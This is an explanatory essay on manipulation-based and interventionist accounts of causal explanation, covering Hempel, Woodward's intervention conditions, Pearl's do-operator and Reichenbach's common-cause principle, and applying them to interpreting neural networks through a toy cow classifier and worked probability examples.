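# Causal explanation by intervention, and its use in explaining learned systems

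## Explaining a system by what would change it

A causal explanation says why something happens by citing its causes. Philosophers of science have long asked what such an explanation provides that a correct prediction does not. A falling barometer often predicts a storm well but does not cause it. On manipulation-based accounts, explaining what a system does means saying which changes to the system would change what it does. Turning a barometer's dial neither causes nor prevents a storm, so the reading does not explain the storm.

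The idea has a long history among both experimenters and philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces it from R. G. Collingwood in 1940 to the present. Some versions define causation in terms of human action. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. This definition has trouble with causes that no one can manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates that caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. The interventionist account, developed mainly by the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, does not refer to an agent. It defines causes by what would happen under an intervention, which is roughly a change to one variable that can affect the outcome only through that variable,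 whether or not a person makes the change.

### Deriving an event from laws

For much of the twentieth century, the leading account of explanation was instead the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), which treats an explanation as an argument. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) proposed it in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* to describe what it takes to answer "why?" and not only "what?". Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, writes the premises as a list of general laws, L1 to Lr, and a list of particular facts, C1 to Ck. The conclusion, E, describes the event to be explained. The premises must be true, and E must follow from them but not from the facts alone.

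The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates Hempel's model with the position of Mars on some future date. Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities together entail where Mars will be. In Hempel's view, this argument explains the position because it shows that the laws and the facts gave reason to expect it. If the laws are only statistical, Hempel required that they make the event highly probable.

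This makes explaining and predicting nearly the same. The argument about Mars is a prediction if an astronomer gives it before the event and an explanation if she gives it afterwards. But Hempel's model does not count a prediction as an explanation if it relies on a generalization that merely happens to be true. If every member of a certain school board is bald, one can predict that a given member is bald, but membership does not explain his baldness. The model therefore needs a way to tell laws from other true generalizations, and Hempel admitted that he had no satisfactory criterion. He could not require that an explanation cite causes, because he wanted to account for causation in terms of regularities.

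Even if we grant the laws, the model counts too many arguments as explanations. By its standard, the length of a flagpole's shadow can "explain" the flagpole's height. So can an argument from the philosopher Wesley Salmon explain why a man doesn't get pregnant: men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and therefore Jones fails to get pregnant. The argument is sound and its general premise has no exceptions, but the pills have nothing to do with why Jones doesn't get pregnant. Some philosophers replied that derivation from laws is still part of explanation and that the model needs only some further condition. The manipulation-based diagnosis is more direct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, changing whether Jones takes the pills would not change whether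 he gets pregnant.

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues the matter on Hempel's home ground, with a textbook derivation that fits the older model perfectly. The task is to explain the strength of the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. One divides the wire into short segments, applies Coulomb's law to each, and adds up the contributions. The result is

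E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Here are a law, some facts and a valid deduction. But the derivation also shows what the field would have been otherwise. Double the charge and the field doubles; measure at twice the distance and it halves. With the same law and the same method of adding up segments, a physicist can work out the field for a wire that someone has bent into a circle or wound into a coil. She can see, too, that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron. Woodward locates the explanatory force here, in the answers to what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", and he holds that answering a range of them is both necessary and sufficient for explaining.

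If Woodward is right, explanation does not require laws. His example is an equation relating a plant's height to the water and fertilizer it receives. No one would call this a law of nature, and it fails if the plant is drowned or heated to 1,000°C. Within its limits, it still explains the plant's height, provided that giving more water would change the height by the amount given by the equation. This matters for any subject with many dependable relationships but few laws, such as the study of neural networks.

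### Variables, graphs and structural equations

To say exactly which changes would change what, interventionists use causal models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) builds one for a gas grill. Its variables are quantities that can take different values: the gas knob, the gas level, the flame and the cooking of the meat each run from 0 to 3, while the gas connection, the igniter and the presence of meat on the grill are each 0 or 1. Three equations relate them:

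- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

These are structural equations. Each one states how the variable on the left depends on its direct causes on the right, and unlike in algebra, the order matters. One could rearrange the last equation to calculate the flame from the state of the meat, but changing the meat would not change the flame. A causal graph shows the same structure with an arrow from each direct cause to the variable it affects, but leaves out the arithmetic. The graph has an arrow from the igniter to the flame, but only the equation specifies that the flame's two causes multiply. Both the equations and the graph hold only under certain background conditions, in this case enough oxygen for a flame to burn.

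Suppose that the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the cook has pressed the igniter and there is meat on the grill. Then the gas level is 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. If someone then intervenes to make the flame low regardless of the gas (the encyclopedia suggests kerosene and a match), we work out the result by replacing the equation for the flame with Flame = 1 and leaving the other equations as they are. On the graph, this removes the arrows leading into the flame. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level remains 3, because a change to the flame follows only the arrows leading out of it.

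Pearl writes such a change as do(Flame = 1) to distinguish it from the observation that Flame = 1. A cook who sees a low flame, and knows that the gas is connected and the igniter is on, can infer that the knob is at 1, but a cook who produced the low flame with kerosene can infer nothing about the knob from it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happens to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability that Y would have if an intervention made X equal to x. The first is often enough for prediction, but a manipulation-based explanation requires the second.

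### Neural networks, and why the weights are not enough

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a great many small steps. Its input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network consists of units in successive layers. A unit takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero:

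h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A forward pass computes all the activations in order, from the input to the output. In a classifier, a network that sorts its inputs into kinds, the last layer gives each label a score, and the network picks the label with the highest score. The network uses the same weights for every input, but its activations vary.

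Engineers choose the data, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but they don't set the weights by hand. The weights usually start at random values. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, cite 70 billion of these adjustable numbers for the largest version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023.

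The formula for a unit has the form of a structural equation. It gives the unit's activation as a function of its direct causes, and it still holds if someone overwrites one of those causes. Anyone with the weights therefore has a complete and exact causal model of the network's computation, which no neuroscientist has for any brain. So it seems odd that researchers still describe networks as black boxes.

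Millière and Buckner reply that one could write out an entire language model as a single mathematical function and still have no useful explanation of what it does in a particular context. They use the term "re-description fallacy" for the belief that phrases such as "next-token prediction" (a token is a word or a piece of one) or "matrix multiplication" are enough to explain how a model works. Very different processes fit those phrases. A network that answers an exam question by some general method and one that recalls the answer from its training data would both multiply matrices. They consider recall a serious possibility because, in some experiments, networks learned randomly assigned labels for huge sets of items, where there was no general method to find.

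This is in some tension with Woodward's own criterion. If answering a range of what-if questions is enough for explanation, the weights seem to qualify, since one can change any input or activation, run the forward pass and read off the result. The best response is probably that the weights let someone compute each answer separately but do not show which changes matter. The derivation for the wire did, by showing that the wire's shape matters and its metal does not. The variables are also the wrong ones for most purposes, because people want to know whether a network responds to the animal in a picture, and the equations are about unit 4,017 in layer 12. One also cannot tell from the finished weights alone what the network would have learned from other data.

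### A classifier for cows

These distinctions are easier to follow in a small, made-up network that labels photographs as "cow" or not. A real classifier would start from pixels, but this one has just two inputs. x1 is 1 if the photograph shows a cow's shape and 0 if not, and x2 is 1 if it shows grass and 0 if not. Each input is 1 in half of the photographs. The two inputs have the same value in 95% of photographs, because cows mostly stand on grass.

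The network has two internal units and one output, y, where y = 1 means "cow". Unit h1 has a weight of 1 on x1 and 0 on x2, so it copies the cow's shape. Unit h2 has the opposite weights and copies the grass. The output has a weight of 0 on h1 and 1 on h2. As structural equations:

- h1 = x1
- h2 = x2
- y = h2

Four kinds of photograph are possible, in proportions that follow from the figures above.

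| Photograph | Share | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 47.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cow, no grass | 2.5% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass, no cow | 2.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 47.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the causal graph, the arrow from x1, the cow's shape, ends at h1, while a path runs from x2 through h2 to the output. The cow's shape therefore has no effect on the classifier's verdict, even though it predicts that verdict 95% of the time. The classifier is also right 95% of the time, so someone who saw only the photographs and the labels would think it rather good. Nobody can see this structure in a real network by inspection, but here it is known from the start, so we can check a method of explanation against it.

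### Three places to intervene

Researchers can change a learned system at its input, in its internal states or in its training. Zhang, Han and colleagues observe in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that separate research communities formed around these three approaches and often use the same techniques without sharing a vocabulary. Some of these techniques estimate the effect of a change without making it, so they are not interventions. They use gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to very small changes.

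One can intervene on a network's input or on its internal states. An early input method for images covers patches of a picture with grey squares and records how the prediction changes. For the cow classifier, one would edit the grass out of a photograph, which changes x2. To intervene on internal states, one leaves the photograph alone and overwrites an activation during the forward pass, for example by holding h2 at 0. Neither method changes the weights, so both test the network as it is.

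Changing the training produces a different network. One might retrain the cow classifier on photographs in which cows stand on sand as often as on grass, or remove a single photograph from the training set, retrain, and compare the two results. Zhang and colleagues note that testing every example by removing it requires retraining the network once per example. This is seldom practical for large networks, so many methods estimate the result of retraining instead.

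## What counts as an intervention

The first manipulation-based theories defined causes by what people can do and had no technical notion of an intervention. Douglas Gasking proposed in 1955 that we say A causes B when we could produce an event like A as a means to producing an event like B. G. H. von Wright gave a similar definition in 1971. As *Explanation and Understanding Revisited* discusses, he held that p is a cause of q if and only if we could bring about q by doing p, or remove or prevent q by suppressing p. Menzies and Price later put the idea in terms of probability. They compare the probability B would have if a free agent chose to bring about A with the overall probability of B. If the first is higher, A causes B. If the two are equal, any correlation between A and B is spurious.

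These theories are reductive, in that they try to explain causation by something that is not itself causal. But "producing" and "bringing about" already sound like causal words. Von Wright answered that the link between an action and its result is logical, not causal (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces his answer in *An Early Version of an Agency Theory*). If a window stays shut, nobody has opened it, so the window's being open is part of the action of opening it, not an effect of that action. Menzies and Price replied that we know what it is to bring something about before we have any concept of causation, because we have all done one thing to achieve another since early childhood. A child can learn "red" from samples without a definition, and they thought we learn "bringing about" in much the same way.

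### Why a free action is not enough

Even if one of these answers works, free actions do not reliably separate causes from correlations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with two cases. In the first, air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the weather. Menzies and Price expect the correlation between readings and storms to disappear when someone freely sets the dial. But suppose an experimenter checks the air pressure and turns the dial down whenever the pressure is low. Nobody forces her to do this, so her action is free. Storms will still follow low readings, because her choices depend on the pressure, and on their theory the reading will wrongly count as a cause of storms.

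One could also require that the action be uncorrelated with the other causes at work. This requirement has little to do with freedom in the usual sense, and it does not exclude the second case. An experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing for their illness, but receiving a treatment makes them expect to get better, and that expectation speeds their recovery. Even if she chooses the patients by tossing a coin, those who take the drug will recover more often than those who don't, because her action helps them through their expectation rather than through the drug.

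The problem in the first case is the action's causes, and in the second its other effects. Interventionists therefore drop the appeal to freedom and put conditions directly on an action's causes and effects.

### Replacing one equation

For Pearl, an intervention is the operation from the gas grill example: replace one variable's equation and leave the others as they are. In the general form of his models, each equation is

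Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ)

where Paᵢ (for "parents") stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ that the model includes, and Uᵢ for the combined influence of everything it leaves out. Each equation describes a separate mechanism. Pearl assumes that one can disrupt any of these mechanisms without disrupting the others, an assumption that the philosopher Nancy Cartwright disputes. He calls P(Y | do(X = x)) the causal effect of X on Y.

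This definition gives the right answer about the barometer. In the altered model, the dial no longer depends on the air pressure, so setting it leaves the probability of a storm unchanged. But the definition is about equations, and it doesn't specify what an experimenter should check about her actual manipulation. Using it to explain causation may also be circular. If an intervention on X must leave every other mechanism intact, including any by which X affects Y, it is hard to use interventions to explain what it is for X to affect Y.

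### Woodward's four conditions

Woodward's definition does not mention that mechanism. He treats the intervention as a variable in its own right, I, and asks what it takes for I to be an intervention on X with respect to a particular outcome Y. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conditions are roughly these:

- M1: I is the only cause of X, so that X no longer depends on its previous causes.
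- M2: I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M3: nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M4: I does not change any other cause of Y, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

Each condition prevents a particular mistake. Without M1, someone could push a barometer's dial while the air pressure kept moving it too, so the readings would still partly follow the pressure and correlate with storms. M2 rules out placebo effects, and M3 rules out an experimenter who checks the air pressure before she sets the dial. A well-run drug trial tries to meet M2 and M3. A random draw decides who gets the drug, and the other patients get a dummy pill so that both groups have the same expectations.

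M4 guards against changing two things at once. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a cow's shape affects the verdict of the cow classifier, which in fact responds only to grass. He pastes a cow into a photograph of an empty beach, along with a strip of the turf it was standing on. The verdict changes from 0 to 1, and he concludes that the classifier recognizes cows. But his edit changed x2 as well as x1, and only the change in x2 affected the verdict. If he had pasted in the cow without the turf, the verdict would have stayed at 0. The edit also violates M2, because it affects the verdict through the turf. The two conditions will often fail together.

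The exception in M4 is necessary because a cause can act on its effect through intermediate variables. Editing the grass out of a photograph changes the internal unit h2, which is a cause of the verdict. But h2 lies on the path from the grass to the verdict, so its change is part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

An earlier version of the conditions, in Woodward's paper on explanation and invariance, also required that the intervention not correlate with other causes of Y, even by coincidence. For example, if a coin toss decides who gets a drug, it may by chance put most of the younger patients in one group. This imbalance has no common cause behind it, but it still distorts the comparison.

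Because the conditions mention Y, the same act can be an intervention for studying one effect but not another. Handing a patient a pill may be a good intervention for finding out how much of the drug reaches the blood, since the patient's expectations presumably don't alter that amount. It may be a bad one for finding out whether the drug cures anything, because expectations might also affect recovery.

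### How large an effect, and by what route

Pearl's causal effect is the whole distribution of Y once X has a given value, so it includes whatever the other causes of Y contribute. If Y = aX + U, setting X to x gives ax + U. To isolate what X contributes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two interventions in the same background circumstances, B:

effect of changing X from x′ to x = Y under do(X = x) in B − Y under do(X = x′) in B

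In the example, U now cancels out, leaving a(x − x′). When chance plays a part, we take the difference between the expected values of Y instead.

When causes interact, the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others. On the gas grill, raising the gas level from 1 to 3 raises the flame by 2 if the igniter is on and by nothing if it is off. A claim about the size of an effect is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the background conditions.

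A cause can also affect an outcome by more than one route, and the routes can cancel out. Say that an hour's running burns 600 calories but makes the runner hungry enough to eat 600 more. If X is hours of running, Z is extra calories eaten and Y is the runner's calorie surplus, then:

- Z = 600X
- Y = Z − 600X

Y stays at 0 under any intervention on X alone, so running is not a total cause of the surplus. Now suppose a second intervention fixes Z, for example by having a canteen serve the runner the same meals however much he runs. Each hour of running then lowers Y by 600. Running is therefore a direct cause, meaning that changing X still changes Y when separate interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes, since one could always add another step between running and the calories it burns.

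Geneticists meet the same problem when one set of genes backs up another. Suppose one gene complex produces a trait, and a second, normally inactive, takes over if the first fails. Switching off the first has no effect on the trait, so an experimenter who stopped there would conclude that it does nothing. To reveal its effect, the experimenter can hold the second complex inactive and then switch the first on and off.

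Combining interventions can also identify the cause of a single event. One gunman shoots and kills a man, and a second gunman would have done so if the first had not. Preventing the first shot would not have saved the victim, so that intervention alone does not identify the shot as the cause of his death. But if we also hold the second gunman to what he actually did, which was not to fire, then preventing the first shot does save the victim. Accounts of this kind handle many, but not all, of the puzzle cases about single events.

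### Hard and soft interventions

An intervention that meets M1, called a hard intervention, cuts X off from all its previous causes. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines also studied soft interventions, which add a new influence on X and leave the old ones in place. If an experimenter gives randomly chosen people different sums of money, their incomes change, but their jobs still affect their incomes. The experiment can still show whether income affects health, because the sums do not correlate with people's jobs or anything else about them. If those who got more money turn out healthier, and the gift did not improve their health in some other way, the extra income made them healthier.

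Soft interventions are sometimes possible where hard ones are not. For example, adding to someone's income is fairly easy, but holding it at a set level regardless of what else they earn is very hard. Soft interventions fail M1 as it stands, but seem to satisfy Woodward's earlier wording, which requires only that the *change* in X be entirely due to the intervention. Both kinds are possible in a neural network. Holding h2 in the cow classifier at 0 is a hard intervention, because the grass no longer affects it. Adding a randomly chosen amount to the value the grass gives h2 is a soft one.

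### Interventions that nobody could make

The moon's gravity causes the tides, and Pearl's definition allows an intervention on it even though no one can change it. We set the moon's gravitational pull to another value in the model, without specifying what changed it, and use Newton's theory to work out that the tides would differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a setting intervention.

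Woodward's conditions make the case harder, because they describe a process that changes X, and there may be no suitable process. Moving the moon would take something like another massive body, whose own gravity would pull on the oceans and so break M2. Woodward replies that an intervention need not be physically possible, as long as a well-supported theory lets us work out reliably what would happen if the moon's pull changed and nothing else disturbed the tides, as Newton's theory does.

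This requirement is weak, but some supposed causes fail it. If interventions must be possible in Woodward's sense, being a raven does not cause blackness, because nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to change a raven into a kitten while it remained the same animal, and no theory describes what would follow. If setting a variable in an equation is enough, however, being a kitten causes warm-bloodedness. One can write an equation in which warm-bloodedness depends on a variable "animal", with the values lizard, kitten and raven, and setting it to "kitten" instead of "lizard" changes the result. To explain why ravens are black, an investigator should look instead at the genes and biochemical pathways behind the pigment, which one can imagine changing and in some cases can change.

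Philosophers disagree about whether something can be a cause if no one could manipulate it even in principle. Some find it obvious that being a raven makes a bird black. Statisticians such as Paul Holland and Donald Rubin have held that claims about such causes are defective or unclear, and some have extended this view to race and gender. A related difficulty arises when there are too many ways to change the supposed cause. A person can lose weight by dieting or by falling ill, and these would affect lifespan differently, so "obesity shortens life" is unclear until someone specifies the change.

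Quantum entanglement offers some support for requiring that interventions be possible. Most physicists deny that the spin of one entangled particle causes the spin of the other, and physicists commonly take certain theorems to imply that no one can use one particle to manipulate the other. But a conservation law relates the two spins, so a model in which one sets the first spin will show the second changing with it. An account that treats an intervention as merely setting a variable in a model therefore seems to count this as causation, whereas Woodward's stricter account can avoid that conclusion.

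The two views are nearly equivalent for a network's activations, because a researcher can actually overwrite any activation. The difference matters more when the proposed cause is a property such as the topic of a text. A writer can change the topic in many ways, and a network might respond differently to each.

### Is the definition circular?

Conditions M1 to M4 use causal terms throughout, requiring, for example, that I cause X and not cause Y by another route. The definition therefore fails to reduce causation to something else, and interventionists accept this. In the encyclopedia's entry on the subject, Woodward says that critics have, if anything, understated the circularity.

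He replies that the circle is not vicious. To find out whether someone has intervened on X with respect to Y, one needs to know how she changed X and what else affects Y, but not whether X affects Y. M2 requires that any effect of the intervention on Y go through X, but there may be no such effect. An experimenter can therefore use some causal knowledge to gain more. She can first check that her way of turning the dial is unrelated to air pressure, and then see whether storms follow.

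The interventionist account also has content, because it conflicts with a rival theory about what counts as a cause, which a merely circular definition could not do. On the interventionist account, a gardener's failure to water a plant is a cause of the plant's death, because an intervention on whether he waters it would change whether it dies. Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe held that a cause must pass energy or some similar quantity to its effect through a continuous process. On a simple version of their theory, the gardener's failure caused nothing.

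Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, argues that the circle is vicious after all, so Woodward's theory cannot define causation or give the meaning of causal claims. This gives up the definition as well as the reduction. He keeps a sufficient condition for causation that he thinks is true, and recommends reading the theory as an account of intervention and of why manipulating things teaches us what causes what. The part he keeps is probably what matters to someone who wants to know whether an experiment on a neural network shows what it appears to show.

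A different kind of circularity can make a causal model impossible to test. It arises when the model's own notion of intervention decides which real actions count as interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) examines this problem for causal Bayesian networks, which combine a causal graph with a probability for each variable given its direct causes. For example, a model might have an arrow from the barometer to the storm and fit all the weather records. If its owner turns the dial and the chance of a storm stays the same, she can reply that turning the dial was not an intervention on the reading, since a real one would have changed that chance. The paper proves that, under this interpretation, every such network that fits the passive observations is also valid about interventions, so no experiment could refute it. It also proves that four seemingly reasonable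 requirements for interpreting actions together lead to this result, and it sets out five other interpretations that allow experiments to falsify a model. Woodward's conditions again help with the barometer because they let one decide whether turning the dial was an intervention before looking at the weather.

Some philosophers want to remove this circularity. David Lewis analysed claims about what would have happened by comparing possible worlds, and in the relevant worlds a small "miracle" typically produces the supposed change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* describes proposals by Alexander Reutlinger and Luke Glynn to replace Woodward's interventions with such miracles. Glynn keeps Pearl's equations and graphs but hopes to avoid defining causation in causal terms. Woodward answers that the two approaches give different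 verdicts in some cases, such as the ravens and the entangled particles. He also doubts that we could know where to put the miracles without already having causal information. This second objection seems stronger, because the first will not trouble someone who already thinks that ravenhood causes blackness.

### Does causation depend on human agents?

If causes are things that people can manipulate, it is unclear how anything could have had a cause before there were people. Von Wright tried to deal with this by breaking large events into smaller ones of kinds that people can produce. Nobody can make Vesuvius erupt, but people can drop stones on heads and overload roofs, and he thought that we understand the destruction of Pompeii through familiar causal connections like these. Menzies and Price appealed to the resemblance between events that people can't manipulate and events that they can.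 For example, a seismologist can move the plates in a simulation, which resemble continental plates in their intrinsic features.

Both answers depend on a notion of similarity that is hard to explain without mentioning causes. Small models often behave differently from the full-size system because processes that are negligible at one scale become important at another. The seismologist's simulation is relevant only if the same causal processes operate in it and in a real earthquake. But this condition relies on the concept of causation, which Menzies and Price were trying to explain through agency.

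Woodward's conditions avoid the problem because they do not refer to people. A natural process with the right causal history is an intervention, and scientists who look for "natural experiments" are looking for such processes. A manipulation by a human being may not be one, as in the placebo example. But Woodward again gives up the reduction of causation to non-causal concepts. Menzies and Price needed human agency because they wanted a starting point that did not depend on causal concepts, and Woodward has no such starting point.

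Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, gave up the reduction too but kept the emphasis on agents. He now aims to explain why creatures like us came to think in causal terms. This requires that our ancestors were agents, but not that they had a concept of agency, so the charge of circularity no longer applies. He compares causation before there were people to colour. Sunsets were red before anything could see them, because we apply our own standard of redness to the past.

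Price still thinks that Woodward underestimates how much depends on us. In Price's view, agents for whom time runs in the opposite direction would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects, and neither side would be wrong, just as people on both sides of a border can correctly call each other foreigners. He also uses an example from Woodward. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, we don't blame a stranger in a distant city who could have brought some, because we don't treat the stranger's visit as a serious possibility. Woodward admits that such judgments depend partly on our interests, but he holds that once we have settled which changes to consider, their results do not depend on us. Price can accept that about the barometer and the drug. He disagrees about where the concept of causation comes from and how far another kind of agent would have to share it.

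### Other tests, and the role of laws

Cartwright objects that interventionists confuse causation with one way of testing for it. She compares them to operationalists, who held that a scientific claim has meaning only where one can carry out a particular measurement. She points out that there are other ways to detect causes, and that it would be strange to withhold the word "cause" just because one test does not apply.

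Woodward answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that his account concerns what a causal claim means, not how to test it. An epidemiologist can find good evidence that a chemical causes cancer without giving it to anyone. Her evidence supports a claim about what *would* happen if someone intervened on exposure. This seems right as far as it goes. Cartwright also complains that the account relies on a single criterion, when other signs of causation, such as contact or the transfer of energy, might matter more in some cases. Woodward accepts the description but replies that she has given no uncontroversial case in which another criterion gives a better result. It is not obvious that he is wrong, even in the case of the neglected plant, where the criteria do conflict.

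A further objection is that something must make claims about what would happen under an intervention true, and the usual candidates are laws of nature or physical processes. Eric Hiddleston argued in a 2005 review of Woodward's book that one could then explain causation in terms of the laws and leave interventions out.

Suppose patients would be more likely to recover if someone intervened to give them a certain drug. Woodward agrees that this has a deeper explanation, probably in biochemistry. But in his view, it doesn't follow that we can state the biochemistry without further claims about what would happen if things were different. For instance, to say that a molecule binds to a receptor is partly to say what it would do in conditions that may never arise. Hiddleston's proposal would yield a reduction only if someone could describe laws and mechanisms without any such claims, and philosophers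 disagree about whether that is possible.

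## Telling a cause from a common cause and from a reversed cause

When two variables go together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or some third variable may cause both. Suppose that X and Y are each 1 half the time and have the same value in 82% of cases. Both are 1 in 41% of cases, both are 0 in another 41%, and they differ in the remaining 18%, split evenly between the two ways of differing. At least three structures produce exactly these figures:

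- X causes Y. X is a fair coin toss, and Y copies it with an 18% error rate.
- Y causes X. Y is the coin toss, and X copies it with an 18% error rate.
- Z causes both. Z is the coin toss, and X and Y each copy it with a 10% error rate, independently of each other.

If Z causes both X and Y, and each independently copies Z correctly with probability 0.9, then X and Y agree when both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of cases.

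In all three structures, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. Now suppose we intervene to set X to 1. If X causes Y, Y still copies X, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.82. If Y causes X, Y is still a coin toss, so the probability is 0.5. If Z causes both, Y still copies Z, which is 1 half the time, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The same reasoning gives the results of setting Y.

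| Structure | Chance that Y = 1 when we observe X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 when we set X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 when we set Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Z causes both | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each row has a different pair of results in the last two columns, so two interventions are enough to tell the three structures apart. Each intervention must meet Woodward's conditions M1 to M4. For instance, if Z causes both X and Y and an experimenter sets X to match Z, she will find Y = 1 in 90% of the cases where she made X = 1.

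Observing more cases of X and Y would not help, because all three structures would still give the same figures. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. If the combinations of values that would distinguish two models never occur in the observed data, no method that learns from such data alone can guarantee the right answer about interventions. The researchers also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of coloured digits in which the ink's hue tracked the digits' size. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which hue-based labels differed from shape-based ones.

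Khanzadeh and colleagues choose interventions on which the remaining candidate models disagree, then discard the models whose predictions turn out wrong. This guarantees a correct result only if the true model was among the candidates. The table above depends on the same condition, and structures other than the three it lists also fit the figures.

### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that a correlation between two events always has one of the three sources in the table. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out, if A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), then A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. A common cause must make each of its effects more probable. It must also "screen off" one from the other, which means that once we know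 whether C occurred, learning about A tells us nothing more about B:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The same must hold among the cases in which C did not occur.

In the worked example, X and Y both equal 1 in 41% of cases, compared with 25% by chance alone. When Z = 1, both equal 1 in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), and when Z = 0, they do so in 1% (0.1 × 0.1). The correlation therefore disappears within each group. The barometer and the storm have this structure, with air pressure as Z. If the pressure falls but the barometer is stuck, a storm is just as likely as if the barometer were working.

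Reichenbach's example was a small theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.1 if it is not. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. Reichenbach's principle lets us infer a common cause from this pattern over many nights. It doesn't settle what happened on any one night, since the chance that the food was tainted when both actors are ill is about 88%.

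Removing a correlation completely requires taking every common cause into account. If the two actors also shared a damp dressing room that made them ill, their illnesses would still be correlated among the nights with good food.

Some philosophers have described common causes that don't screen off their effects from each other. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process produces a useful chemical with probability 0.8, purely by chance, and releases a pollutant whenever it produces the chemical. Given that the process runs, the two substances appear together with probability 0.8, but screening off would require 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. This objection works if Reichenbach's principle is a generalization about the actual world, but not if the principle is meant to follow from the concept of causation. The principle also needs to be restricted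 to distinct events. A dart that lands in the inner ring of a board also lands within the outer ring, and nobody would look for a common cause of that correlation.

### Graphs that observation cannot separate

A variable that screens off X from Y may not be their common cause. Suppose that X is a coin toss, Z copies X with a 10% error rate, and Y copies Z with a 10% error rate. Z again screens off X from Y, and every combination of X, Z and Y occurs exactly as often as when Z causes both. But setting X to 1 now gives Y = 1 with probability 0.82 instead of 0.5, because X affects Y through Z. So someone with records of all three variables still could not tell from them whether X affects Y.

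Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, give a rule for when this happens. They compare four graphs over three variables:

- a → b → c
- a ← b ← c
- a ← b → c
- a → b ← c

The graphs a → b → c, a ← b ← c and a ← b → c all imply that a and c are independent given b, and the probabilities for any of them can be converted into probabilities for the others. For example, P(a) × P(b | a) and P(b) × P(a | b) both equal P(a, b), so we can reverse the first arrow in a → b → c to get a ← b → c. The graph a → b ← c instead implies that a and c are independent when we ignore b. In general, two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same "v-structures", which are places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. With only X and Y there is one link and no v-structure, so X → Y and Y → X are equivalent.

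Researchers call a set of equivalent graphs a Markov equivalence class. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) explains that a single graph can represent the whole class, with an arrow where the direction is the same in every member and a plain line where it varies. The independencies in the data can establish this graph, but not the directions of its plain lines.

Verma and Pearl describe how to infer causal links, and the direction of some of them, from the independences among variables. One links two variables if no set of other variables makes them independent. One then takes each unlinked pair with a shared neighbour and tests whether the two remain independent when the neighbour is added to the set that made them independent. If they don't, the arrows from both variables point to the neighbour, forming a v-structure. Some of the remaining links can then point only one way, because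 the other way would create a new v-structure or a loop.

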